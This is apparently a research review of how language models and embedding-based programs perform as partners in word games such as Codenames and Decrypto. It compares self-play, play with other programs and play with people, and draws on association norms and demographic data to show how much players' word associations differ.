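In *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval tried 15 models, nine of which could follow the rules reliably. Each pair of models played the same 100 boards in the one-team version, and the score was the number of turns, with a loss counting as 25. The researchers paired four of the nine with one another: GPT-4o (August 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B (both 2024). The table averages these four models' results over pairings.

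| Clue giver and guesser | Average score (lower is better) | Games lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four language models, each with itself | 10.5 | 15% |
| The same four in 12 mixed pairs | 10.9 | 17% |
| Three embedding players, each with itself | 5.9 | 0% |
| word2vec with GloVe, in either order | 12.3 | 23% |

Changing partners affected the language models' results so little that the difference could be chance. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that language models suit a wider range of partners than embedding players do. That holds for these four, but the difference is small partly because the language models did not play especially well with their own copies. Word2vec and GloVe had a perfect record with their own copies, lost it when they were paired with each other, and then did only somewhat worse than the language models.

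Unlike embedding clue givers, the language models often seemed not to check a clue against every card on the board. GPT-4o once gave "Picnic: 2" when its remaining targets were PLATE, TRUNK and BEACH, and the guesser correctly picked PLATE but then wrongly picked JAM. Llama gave "Spark: 2" when BOLT was the assassin. Such clues mislead a copy of the same model as easily as any other partner. But language models also gave clues that no embedding player in the study could have given. OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) gave "Hogwarts: 3", and its copy found SCHOOL, SPELL and LION.

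*Towards a Strong, Human-Compatible Codenames AI Agent* (Zhu, 2025), a master's-level work, addresses the same weakness by combining game-theoretic planning with scores from a language model. The aim is a player that chooses strong moves and also plays well with people.

Differences in playing style affected results more than whether the two players were the same model. Claude's clues covered two cards on average. It lost 30 per cent of games when the guesser was GPT-4o, which nearly always made as many guesses as the clue allowed, and 18 per cent when the guesser was Gemini, which stopped early on 18 per cent of turns. Llama's clues covered only 1.3 cards on average, and it lost between 8 and 13 per cent of games whichever model was guessing. The pattern looks like a mismatch in pragmatics between clue-giver and guesser.

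Stephenson and colleagues tested o1-preview, the strongest language model in the study, only with a copy of itself, because 100 games cost $288. It scored 8.4 and lost 13 per cent of those games. The researchers also kept language models and embedding players on separate teams, because embedding players often produced errors when a clue was outside their vocabulary. The small gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners therefore applies only to language models playing with one another.

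### Harder boards and faster opponents

Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen (2025), in *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames*, paired each model only with itself and varied the board and the opponent. Fourteen models played 130 boards, ten in each of 13 conditions. The opponent was a simple program that uncovered a fixed number of its own words each turn and never made a mistake. OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025) had the best overall score, winning 49.2 per cent of its games. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) won 53.2 per cent of the games it completed, but about 15 per cent of its games ended early because it broke the required format.

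The table gives the percentage of completed games that four of the models won.

| Condition | o3-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent uncovers no words | 80 | 78 | 57 | 63 |
| Opponent uncovers one word a turn | 50 | 33 | 40 | 80 |
| Opponent uncovers two words a turn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Each category on one team | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Categories split between teams | 20 | 10 | 20 | 29 |
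| Concrete words | 80 | 50 | 50 | 89 |
| Abstract words | 20 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Words with one meaning | 80 | 60 | 80 | 56 |
| Words with several meanings | 40 | 33 | 63 | 17 |
| Rare words | 60 | 67 | 60 | 50 |
| Common words | 20 | 30 | 44 | 25 |

With only ten boards per condition, one game changes a result by at least ten percentage points, so most differences between individual models mean little. But the effect of splitting the categories is too large and consistent to dismiss. If all the birds on the board belong to one team, "bird" is a perfect clue. If some are targets and another is the assassin, the clue giver has to find a word that suggests the target birds but not the others, and the guesser has to make the same distinction. All seven models that Hakimov and colleagues examined closely won every game when the categories were kept together, and each won less than 30 per cent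 when they were split.

An opponent that uncovers two words a turn finishes its eight words in four turns. A team that moves first must therefore find nine words with four clues, which takes more than two correct guesses per clue on average. Only DeepSeek-R1 won any games against this opponent. A pair could understand each other well and still lose because its clues were too cautious.

Most models did better with rare words than with common ones. Hakimov and colleagues had expected common words to be easier, as they usually are for people. Rare words may have fewer associations that mislead the guesser, which would also fit the better results for words with a single meaning.

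Clue givers had to list their target words, and the guessers did not see these lists. On the first turn, o3-mini listed more than four targets on average, but the guesser chose considerably fewer words, even though it was a copy of the same model.

### Illegal clues in the MindGames arena

Competitions can test many more agents than a single research team can. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a contest at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, in which 76 teams submitted 944 agents to play Codenames and three other games. Each Codenames game had two teams of two players, and an illegal clue ended the game immediately.

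In the first stage, 85.4 per cent of Codenames games ended in a rule violation. In the final stage, 38.6 per cent did (339 of 879 games), typically because a clue giver directly revealed a hidden word. One of the leading small agents, from the team In2AI, played 69 final-stage games, of which 34 ended with an opponent's illegal clue, four with its own, and 31 normally. The organisers therefore describe the Codenames rankings as a mixture of strategic skill and the ability to avoid errors.

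In2AI built its agent by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful play. The agent came first in the unrestricted division of the track that combined Codenames with two other games, ahead of agents that used OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 (2025) with written instructions. This is weak evidence that it communicated better. In the division for small models, In2AI was rated well above its nearest rivals in the other two games, but slightly below the third-placed team in Codenames. The ratings also pool each agent's games, so they do not show how well an agent understood any particular partner.

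### Decrypto: clear to a partner, obscure to an eavesdropper

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts the board game Decrypto for a team of two and an eavesdropper. The clue giver has to give hints that their teammate will understand but the eavesdropper will not. The team shares four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4, which stay the same throughout the game. Each turn, the clue giver draws a code of three different digits and gives a hint for the keyword matching each digit, in order. If the keywords are STAR, JAZZ, THUNDER and PLANE and the code is 2-3-4, the hints might be "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff".

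The guesser knows the keywords, but the eavesdropper does not. They guess the code separately, and then everyone sees the code and both guesses. If the guesser is wrong, the team gets a miscommunication token. If the eavesdropper is right, she gets an interception token. The team loses if either side collects two tokens, and wins if it survives eight turns.

On the first turn, the eavesdropper can only guess at random among the 24 possible codes. After that, she can compare each new hint with the old ones. Once "lightning" and "Zeus" have both stood for digit 3, she can match "storm" to that digit without knowing the keyword. The player giving hints therefore has to make them clear enough for a partner to understand, but not so obvious that the eavesdropper can work out the code.

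Lupu and colleagues express this by extending the Rational Speech Act model. For a set of hints u and a code m, the clue giver's utility is

U(u, m) = β · log L₀(m | u) + ε · log(1 − E(m | u))

L₀ is the probability that a literal listener who knows the keywords finds the code, and E is the probability that the eavesdropper does. The weights β and ε, each between 0 and 1, reflect how much a miscommunication or an interception would matter on this turn. Suppose an obvious set of hints gives L₀ = 0.9 and E = 0.7, and a subtler set gives L₀ = 0.7 and E = 0.2. With both weights at 1, the utilities are about −1.31 and −0.58, so the subtler hints are better. On the last turn, if the eavesdropper has no interceptions yet, a single interception cannot lose the game, so ε is 0 and the obvious hints are better.

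The guesser can use the same reasoning in reverse. Suppose the hint "light" could mean STAR or THUNDER. If earlier hints have given THUNDER away, a careful clue giver would avoid another obvious hint for it, so STAR is more likely. To work this out, the guesser has to consider what the clue giver thinks the eavesdropper knows.

### Loose associations and unfamiliar partners

Avoiding the eavesdropper often requires loose associations, which are risky with an unfamiliar partner. Lupu and colleagues measured this risk with two embedding players, one using GloVe and the other word2vec. For each digit, the clue giver picked a hint at random from the K nouns closest to that digit's keyword, leaving out any closer to another keyword. The guesser matched each hint to the closest keyword in its own embedding.

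As in Codenames, a pair with the same embedding never made a mistake, however large K was. A larger K only made the hints more varied and harder to intercept. Pairs with different embeddings did well when K was small, but most of their games ended in miscommunication when K was above 128. The subtle hints that made self-play strong did not work with a partner that had different associations. For example, "oil" was the 50th closest noun to "fire" in GloVe, but it was not among the closest 1,000 in word2vec.

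Lupu and colleagues set K to 16 for the other experiments, a value at which the two embeddings still agreed reasonably well. At this setting, the embedding pairs outperformed all the language-model pairs, which included GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. But pairs that combined a language model with an embedding player did poorly.

The language models showed no gap between self-play and cross-play. Results depended most on which model did the guessing, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, caused the most miscommunications. This agrees with the Codenames results, and shared training text may partly explain the lack of a gap. Another likely reason is that the models' hints were too obvious. The eavesdropper won the great majority of games between language models, and Lupu and colleagues found the models much worse at giving hints than at intercepting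 them. Obvious hints work with almost any partner, just as the embedding players had little trouble with each other when K was small. A model that gave subtler hints might do better overall and still show a larger gap.

Lupu and colleagues tried 625 combinations of prompts with each of the two Llama models and found little effect on game length, so the wording of the instructions probably did not cause the low scores.

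### Replaying human games

To test the models with human hints, Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which two people played against Llama 3.1 70B as the eavesdropper. They gave the same hints to other guessers and kept the eavesdropper's original guesses. Each language model went through the ten games three times. The last column below is calculated from the number of miscommunications and the length of the games.

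| Guesser | Miscommunications per ten games | Average turns per game | Games won | Turns guessed correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original human partner | 11.0 | 6.9 | 40% | 84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 12.7 | 6.6 | 17% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 5.5 | 7% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 5.2 | 3% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 4.7 | 3% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 19.7 | 4.4 | 0% | 56% |
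| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0 | 3.0 | 0% | 33% |
| GloVe | 20.0 | 3.1 | 0% | 35% |
| word2vec | 20.0 | 2.7 | 0% | 26% |

Success with other programs was a poor predictor of success with people. When given human hints, the embedding players lost every game through miscommunication, although they had never misunderstood their own copies. The distilled DeepSeek model had been the strongest language model when playing with other language models, but it did worse than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with human hints.

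Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), which reasoned at length before answering, came much closer to the human guessers in accuracy than its win rate suggests. Two misses lose a game, so small differences in accuracy add up over several turns. If each turn were independent, a guesser who was right 84 per cent of the time would miss at most once in eight turns in about 63 per cent of games, compared with about 18 per cent for a guesser who was right 66 per cent of the time. Ten games is also a very small sample, and Lupu and colleagues do not claim that their non-expert players were representative.

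The larger problem with a replay is that the human clue giver cannot adjust to the new guesser. In a live game, someone whose partner misread a loose hint for PLANE could choose a plainer one next time. In the replay, the next hint still depends on what the original partner did, although the model can learn from the earlier hints and codes. The two people also took turns at the same computer, and some hints may have drawn on things they knew about each other. The replay shows whether a model can follow hints meant for somebody else, and it probably underestimates how well the same model would do in a live game.

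Some models were also good at intercepting human hints. With DeepSeek-R1 or Claude 3.7 as the eavesdropper, the human teams would have won only 20 per cent of their games. DeepSeek-R1 was the best eavesdropper, intercepting slightly more often than Claude, but as the guesser it misunderstood the clue giver far more often.

### Predicting what the eavesdropper knows

Lupu and colleagues also tested perspective-taking directly by asking each model, after it had given its hints, to predict the eavesdropper's guess. The eavesdropper found the code on about 52 per cent of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that she would find it on nearly every turn. These models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 (December 2024). Stressing in the prompt that the eavesdropper did not know the keywords made no difference.

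Lupu and colleagues fault the models for reasoning as though the eavesdropper could see the keywords, and for giving hints that the models themselves predicted she would decode.

The prediction rate alone is weaker evidence than it seems. Each model had to name a single code, and the correct code may well be the eavesdropper's most likely guess even when she has only an even chance of finding it. A model that always named the correct code would be right about 52 per cent of the time, and Llama's predictions were less accurate than the other models'. The models' written reasoning is stronger evidence. Most models expected an interception even on the first turn, when the eavesdropper had no basis for a guess, and only Llama pointed out that she could do no better than chance.

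Two further tests adapted a classic experiment in which children open a sweet box, find pencils inside, and then say what they or another child had expected to find. A model playing the eavesdropper first guessed the four keywords. In separate prompts, Lupu and colleagues then revealed the keywords and asked what the model had thought they were before, or what a second eavesdropper would have thought. Most models avoided the basic mistake of answering with the real keywords, but none reproduced its original guess more than 10 per cent of the time. This standard is demanding because the model had to reconstruct all four words without seeing its earlier answer.

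A version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on theory-of-mind stories did slightly worse at the game than the original model, both as an eavesdropper on human hints and as a guesser.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still cites Decrypto as showing that reasoning models do worse than older models that answer directly. This is true of the theory-of-mind tests but not of the human replay, where the best guesser was a reasoning model. In these models, the ability to explain another player's beliefs on request was partly separate from the ability to understand that player's hints.

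### Choosing the same word without discussion

Some tests remove the clue altogether and ask two players to settle on the same word. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, base theirs on Schelling points, which are choices that stand out to people who cannot confer. Two copies of a model each get a profession and have to choose the same word from a list of four. If one is a tailor and the other a surgeon, the list might be "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what they know about each other:

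- If both know the other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which fits both.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but not the other way round, they should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring.
- If neither knows, they should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either profession.

Fourteen models played 90 games each in this July 2026 study. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two conditions. It struggled when neither player knew the other's profession, unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other models, which were smaller, succeeded only 20 to 30 per cent of the time when just one player knew the other's profession. They often chose a word from their own profession even when their partner had no way of knowing that profession.

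Gemini 3.1 Pro, a recent model, kept track of differences in knowledge far better than the smaller models did. But it also generated the scenarios, and each model played only with itself. Two people might not choose "bicycle" either, since the players do not learn how the list was made, and Rocca and colleagues had no human results for comparison.

*Word Synchronization Challenge* (Cazalets and Dambre, 2025) describes a game in which two players each say a word, see both words, and try again until they say the same one. They have no list to choose from, may not repeat a word, and have at most 20 rounds. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in all 20 games with a copy of itself, GPT-4o mini in 90 per cent and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 75 per cent. Mixed pairs did worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded in 60 per cent of games with GPT-4o mini and 50 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo, even though both partners were stronger models.

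The models were older and each pair played only 20 to 40 games, but the pattern differs from the one in Codenames and Decrypto. A Codenames guesser only has to recognise which cards fit a clue, so two players can have somewhat different associations and still agree. In this game, they have to produce exactly the same word, so even a small difference in associations can prevent a match.

Sharing associations can also be a handicap. *Improvisational Games as a Benchmark for Social Intelligence of AI Agents* (Parikh and Ghosal, 2026) uses a spoken game called Connections, which is unrelated to the newspaper puzzle. One player, the setter, thinks of a secret word and reveals its first letter. One of the guessers then gives a clue to any word that begins with that letter. If another guesser works out the clued word and the setter does not, the setter must reveal the next letter of the secret word.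 A good clue therefore relies on something that the guessers know and the setter doesn't.

GPT-4o (2024) played all three roles in 19 games. Of 1,575 clues, the setter blocked 46 per cent by finding the word, the other guesser got 47 per cent wrong, and 7 per cent earned a new letter. If the setter and the guesser had each solved 46 per cent of the clues independently, about 25 per cent would have earned a letter. The actual figure was much lower, presumably because copies of one model tend to solve and miss the same clues.

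Parikh and Ghosal then gave the players different professions, ages and cultural backgrounds. When the players knew one another's backgrounds, they could use them in their clues. Without that information, they did not vary their clues to find out what a partner knew, as a person might with a stranger.

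## Recorded human games and association data

A partner model has to capture how one person's associations differ from another's. Cserháti, Kolláth and colleagues (2022), in *Codenames as a Game of Co-occurrence Counting*, point out that if everyone ranked the cards identically, clue givers would know the outcome of every clue in advance, and two-team Codenames would come down to calculation, as in chess. Word-association tests and recorded games show how much real players' associations differ.

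### How much people's associations differ

In a free-association test, a person sees a cue word and types the first words that come to mind. The Small World of Words project runs this test online in 20 languages and asks for three answers to each cue. Its English data cover more than 12,000 cues, with 100 people answering each one.

A shared set of common words makes up most of the answers, but there are also many rare ones. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) covers about 870,000 answers from 22,000 people. Of the different words they gave, 57.5 per cent occurred only once, but these words made up less than 6 per cent of all answers.

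*Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) reports an average of 38 different first answers per English cue. When the cue was "beach", 47 per cent of people said "sand" and the rest gave 29 other words. Two people picked at random would therefore both say "sand" about 22 per cent of the time.

A guesser has an easier job, because the cards on the board narrow the choice. In *Semantic Memory Search and Retrieval in a Novel Cooperative Word Game* (Kumar, Steyvers and Balota, 2021), 75 pairs of students who did not know each other played a game called Connector. The clue giver saw two marked words on a board of 20 and gave one word to link them. For EXAM and ALGEBRA, 71 per cent of clue givers said "math". For DANCE and CIRCLE, only 13 per cent gave the most common clue, "spin". Between them, clue givers gave an average of 18 different clues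 for each pair of words.

Guessers found both words on the first attempt 69 per cent of the time when the words were closely related, 32 per cent when moderately related and 21 per cent when distant. Random guessing would succeed about once in 190 attempts, so even the clues for distant words helped guessers a lot. But strangers usually failed on the first try at the looser links that fast play in Codenames depends on.

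Shen and colleagues estimated the same thing by calculating how often a randomly paired clue giver and guesser from their experiments would have succeeded. The rate was 32 per cent in the first experiment, which had five nouns and eight possible clues, against 10 per cent by chance. In two later experiments with three nouns, it was 43 and 39 per cent, against 33 per cent by chance. Those boards were unusually hard because the researchers had picked words on which their models disagreed.

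Pooled association norms show how varied a population is, but because each German participant answered only 14 to 18 cues, they contain very little about whether one person's unusual answers go together, as a sailor's readings of "bow" and "deck" would. A clue giver could use the norms to choose a sensible first clue for a stranger, but they would not help it much in building a partner model, which requires working out what kind of person the stranger is.

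### Predicting what people choose

Shen and colleagues also compared several sources of association. The simplest used bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words in text, and scored an adjective a for a noun n as

s(n, a) = P(a | n) / P(a)

The bigram measure is how much more often an adjective appears with a noun than the adjective's overall frequency would suggest. For HEART and PHONE, it favoured "empty", as did most people. Word2vec favoured "insane", and the ConceptNet database favoured "rough".

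In the third experiment, which gave clue givers and guessers the same boards, the bigram measure's top choice matched the most common human choice on 59 per cent of guessers' items. Word2vec matched 44 per cent and ConceptNet 21 per cent, with chance at 33. For clue givers, the figures were 51, 38 and 29 per cent. The result reversed for clue givers in the second experiment, where bigrams matched only 13 per cent. Nearly half of the noun–adjective pairs on those boards had a bigram count of effectively zero. Using counts from Twitter messages, which had fewer gaps, raised the figure to 37 per cent. Bigrams may have had an advantage because every clue was an adjective and every card a noun, and adjectives and nouns often appear next to each other in sentences.

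In Connector, where people could give any word as a clue, Kumar and colleagues found that human association norms predicted clues better than text embeddings did. They averaged the positions of the two target words and took the nearest other word as the predicted clue. With the English Small World of Words data, this gave the most popular human clue for 22 per cent of the 60 word pairs, compared with 8 per cent for GloVe and 3 per cent for word2vec. The best version counted indirect links as well as direct ones, so two words could be close because both led to a third.

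Aeschbach and colleagues found a similar advantage when predicting how closely related people judge two words to be. The best embedding built from German associations had an average correlation of 0.73 with human judgments, compared with about 0.5 for two embeddings built from text. Part of this advantage is expected, since thinking of a clue is much like answering an association test. But most of the simulations used word2vec or GloVe embeddings as partners, and these results suggest that a human partner would differ from them considerably.

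### Language models' associations

Researchers can give a language model the same test by prompting it many times with each cue, with each run taking the place of one human participant. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) describes the LLM World of Words, a collection made by repeating the English test 100 times per cue with Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku.

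Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that this collection came without a stated temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks words it considers less likely. They therefore ran their own test with 490 of the cues, three open models and four temperatures. They measured variability as the number of different first answers to a cue. To measure typicality, they started with the strength of each answer r to a cue c:

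S(c, r) = number of people who answered r ÷ number of people who answered c

They then standardised it over all the different answers that people gave to that cue:

Z(c, r) = (S(c, r) − mean strength) ÷ standard deviation

A model's typicality is its average Z over all its answers. In an invented example, six of ten people respond to "beach" with "sand", two with "sea", one with "sun" and one with "towel". The strengths are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.21, so "sand" has a Z of 1.70. The ten people average 0.82. A model that says "sand" every time scores 1.70, more than twice the people's average, because it never gives the rarer answers. The most human-like score is therefore the one closest to the people's average.

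| Respondent | Temperature | Different first answers per cue | Typicality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

No model matched the human balance of common and varied answers at any temperature. Raising the temperature made Mistral's answers nearly as varied as people's, but many of the new answers were ones that few or no people give. Across all 490 cues, Mistral gave 9,749 different words, compared with 9,175 from people. Qwen's answers barely changed. It gave "sand" all 100 times, and Rodriguez and colleagues compare it to a single "prototypical" person.

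The most common association is a good first clue for a stranger, and Qwen's answers would often serve well. But their typicality varied a lot between cues, so its one answer was unusual for some words. A partner model also needs to represent the 53 people who did not say "sand". A high temperature is a poor substitute, because it makes each answer more random without making the answers fit together as one person's would. Rodriguez and colleagues did not ask the models to answer as particular people or to list what different people might say, so the models may capture more human variety than these samples show. The models were also fairly small.

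Tests with larger models support the same conclusion. Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, asked three models for associations to 40 emotional words in Slovene. The overlap with human answers was 23 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 18 per cent for Llama 3.3 and 14 per cent for a model adapted to Slovene. For comparison, the researchers say two sets of human answers seldom overlap by more than 40 per cent. People gave rhymes, film references and family memories. The paper takes its title from one person's answer to *resnica* ("truth"), which was *ni plenica* ("no diaper").

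Vintar and Javoršek also found that the models' answers to negative words were more negative than people's. One reason may be that people often answer with an opposite, while the models almost never did. That difference could matter in a word game. In Connector, for example, the most common clue for QUIET and WAR was "peace", an opposite of WAR.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that human associations covered a wider range of words than the models' did, even though the human data contained fewer answers. The human associations also better predicted separate ratings of how concrete or emotional words are.

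People and a model can associate words differently even when they use the same strategy. *Strategy and structure in Codenames*, a 2025 comparison of people and GPT-4, found that both mostly relied on pairwise relatedness, judging how strongly a clue connects with each card separately. They chose differently because their underlying concepts differed. Human clue givers were also sensitive to the structure of the game in a way that GPT-4 was not. Models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, may have closed this gap in planning, but their choices would still differ from a partner's as long as their associations did.

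### What players' backgrounds predict

Cultural Codes, which Shaikh and colleagues built from their version of Codenames Duet, is the largest public dataset on how players' backgrounds affect play. It contains 794 games and 7,703 turns by 153 players. The researchers recruited the players through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paired them automatically. To draw out different readings, they took the Duet words that have several meanings and used the 100 most abstract. Clue givers aimed at only 1.24 words per turn on average, and the players won 199 games and lost 595.

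All players gave their age, country and whether English was their native language. Most also completed longer surveys on education, marital status, personality, politics and moral values. Shaikh and colleagues then trained small language models to predict each step of a turn, with and without both players' survey answers. The table compares one of these models, T5, when it had no background information and when it had the set of answers that helped it most. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words the prediction shares with what the player chose or wrote.

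| What the model predicts | No background | Best set of answers | Which set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clue giver's target words | 32.6 | 34.6 | Morals and politics |
| Clue | 23.9 | 26.5 | Morals and politics |
| Clue giver's explanation | 69.2 | 70.4 | Full demographics |
| Guesses | 65.0 | 67.3 | Age, country, native language |
| Guesser's explanation | 54.7 | 58.1 | Morals and politics |

A sixth task was to predict whether the guesser would pick the word the clue giver intended. Without background information, three other models scored 0.57, where random answers score 0.50. Adding personality answers raised the best of them to 0.67, the largest gain in the study. Adding only age, country and native language lowered all three scores.

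Background information therefore helped only a little, and no single trait stood out across the tasks. The table also slightly overstates the benefit because it shows the best of five sets each time. A second model, BART, predicted clues worse with the basic demographics than with none (20.6 against 23.0). Giving T5 every survey answer seldom produced the best result, probably because the answers overlap and a small model can pick up accidental patterns in them.

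These gains also do not show that clue givers were adjusting to their partners. The models received both players' answers, so they could have predicted clues better from the clue giver's answers alone. Shaikh and colleagues kept each clue giver's turns together in either the training or the test data, but the same guesser could appear in both. With only 153 players, detailed survey answers come close to identifying a person, so some of the gain may reflect individual habits that the models had already seen.

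In some cases, adding background information changed the model's clue for the better. Its clue for MATCH went from "game" to "cricket", for BOND from "connection" to "james", and for UNDERTAKER from "funeral" to "wrestler". The new clues are better for someone who knows the reference but worse for someone who doesn't. In a sample of 100 predicted clues, 33 were more specific or more general than the human clue, and in 21 of those the two players differed in race or country. For another 43, the survey answers made no difference, mostly when both players were white or North American. That group dominated the data, so its associations were already the model's default.

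### Inferring a partner's group from guesses

White, Pandey and Pan (2024), in *Communicate to Play*, used Cultural Codes to build a clue giver that infers which group its partner resembles. They started with GloVe and trained an extra layer that moved each clue closer to the cards people had picked in response and away from the others. This raised the share of human guesses that the embedding reproduced from 43 to 61 per cent, measured on players left out of training. In many cases it also made the embedding worse at finding the words that clue givers had intended, because people often missed them. A clue giver needs this kind of model to predict a partner's mistakes.

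They then trained separate embeddings on players with different backgrounds and tested each on held-out players from its own group and from the rest.

| Players whose guesses the embedding predicts | Trained on the same group | Trained on other groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate degree | 60% | 51% |
| Bachelor's degree | 61% | 56% |
| High school or associate degree | 58% | 51% |
| United States | 61% | 56% |
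| Other countries | 59% | 55% |
| Liberal | 60% | 55% |
| Conservative | 59% | 58% |
| Under 30 | 57% | 59% |
| Over 30 | 60% | 60% |

Education made the most difference and age made none. Some of the other results are hard to interpret. Training on players of the same gender helped by almost five points for men but not at all for women, and training on players of the same religion helped only for Catholics. The test used about a tenth of the dataset, so a few unusual players could produce differences of that size.

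The clue giver keeps one literal listener Lᵢ for each group i, along with a running score wᵢ for how well that listener explains the partner's guesses. After a clue c and a guess g, it updates the score:

wᵢ(new) = β · wᵢ(old) + (1 − β) · Lᵢ(g | c)

The constant β sets how much weight earlier turns keep. The program then picks the group with the highest score, without ever asking the partner about their background. It plans for a listener from that group as a Rational Speech Act speaker would, with a penalty for the chance that the listener picks a neutral or losing card.

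This clue giver cannot hedge because it plans only for the most likely group. In the earlier BANK example, "loan" was the better clue until the probability of type A passed 0.625, but this clue giver would switch to "river" as soon as type A became slightly more likely. Averaging over the groups would avoid this early switch.

White and colleagues tested the method on 100 boards. They grouped players by education because it had shown the largest differences. The guesser was an embedding trained on players with a high school or associate degree, while the clue giver had listeners only for bachelor's and graduate degrees. This clue giver won more games than Rational Speech Act clue givers that used only one of those listeners, and those won more than a clue giver that chose the word closest to its target. When the language model Llama 2 7B was the guesser, a clue giver with listeners for all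 three education groups did best.

The clue giver had no listener for its partner's actual group in either test, and a language model has no education level to infer. The gain must therefore have come from switching to whichever listener best matched the guesses so far, regardless of its label. This is encouraging for play with strangers, but every partner was a program. The embedding guesser was also trained the same way as the clue giver's listeners, which probably made it easier to predict than a person would be.

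### Stereotypes and the partner's own moves

Traits such as country and education only roughly predict what someone associates with a word. For example, many people in cricketing countries don't follow cricket. Shaikh and colleagues warn that models trained on such data can learn stereotypes and that others could use the models to track people without consent. White and colleagues caution against relying heavily on demographics for similar reasons.

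The BANK example shows how such a model can help on average and still treat some people badly. Suppose that 70 per cent of a group are type A, who think of riverbanks when they hear "river". A clue giver who knows only the group would say "river", which succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.48, three percentage points better than the 0.45 for "loan". This choice raises the success rate for type A members from 45 to 60 per cent but lowers it for the rest of the group from 45 to 20 per cent. A user who is untypical of their group would get worse clues from each new system that reasoned this way.

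The partner's moves can quickly correct the error. If type B is three times as likely as type A to make the partner's first guess, the probability of type A falls from 0.70 to about 0.44, and "loan" becomes the better clue again. Bills and colleagues showed that this kind of Bayesian learning can work between programs without any demographic information. However, the program still needs some basis for choosing its first clue and its initial set of partner types.

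The effect sizes suggest relying more on a partner's moves than on their background. In Cultural Codes, knowing the players' backgrounds improved most predictions by only one to three points, while 100 people give dozens of different answers to an ordinary cue. Most of the variation therefore seems to lie within groups. An AI could reasonably use background to help define the set of partner types, or to adjust its first clue slightly if the user has offered the information, as long as a couple of guesses are enough to outweigh it. No study here compared moves with background as sources of information about real partners.

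### Recordings with no AI in them

Nobody in Cultural Codes or the association norms reacts to an AI. When a model trained on the recordings proposes a clue that no one gave, no guesser is there to test it. Shaikh and colleagues could check only whether the model's clue matched the human one, which it did about 26 per cent of the time. Many of the other clues might have worked, since people in Connector found many different ways to link the same two words. A matching clue might also have failed, because the original guesser may have misread it.

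The same problem limited the replayed Decrypto games, in which the human clue giver could not respond to the new guesser. People may also play differently when they know or suspect that their partner is a program. They might avoid jokes and local references, stick to dictionary meanings, or give up on a partner after one strange clue. Any of these would change which associations the partner model has to predict.

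## Live word games between people and AI

In a live game, unlike a recorded one, the person can react to the AI's clues and guesses. According to Axios' *Word games show AI's limitations* (2019), one contestant's program in an early Codenames competition linked UNDERTAKER and MATCH with "Wrestlemania", a clue that works well if the guesser knows the wrestling event. Adam Summerville, who hosted the competitions and worked on the first tournament of players built on word embeddings, said the next big step was to build programs that learn to understand their teammates over several games. Live trials since then have mostly been small and have seldom kept partners together for long.

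### Forty games with ten people

In *Word Autobots*, Jaramillo, Charity and colleagues (2020) tested two embedding-based programs with human partners. One used the embedding from the language model GPT-2. The other combined word2vec and GloVe, which together had worked with the widest range of partners in the 2019 tournament. Ten people each played four one-team games, two with each program, once as guesser and once as clue-giver. In each game, the pair had to find eight target words.

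| Program and its role | Games won, out of 10 | Average turns per win | Correct cards per game | Wrong cards per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, giving clues | 6 | 11.0 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| word2vec with GloVe, giving clues | 4 | 12.3 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| GPT-2, guessing | 3 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| word2vec with GloVe, guessing | 8 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |

The people and programs won 21 of their 40 games. The two programs won 60 per cent of their games with each other, in either order, so a person was roughly as difficult a partner as a program with a different embedding. A pair that found one card per turn without a mistake would win in eight turns, but even the best combination in the table took almost 11. With copies of themselves, both programs won in about eight turns on average.

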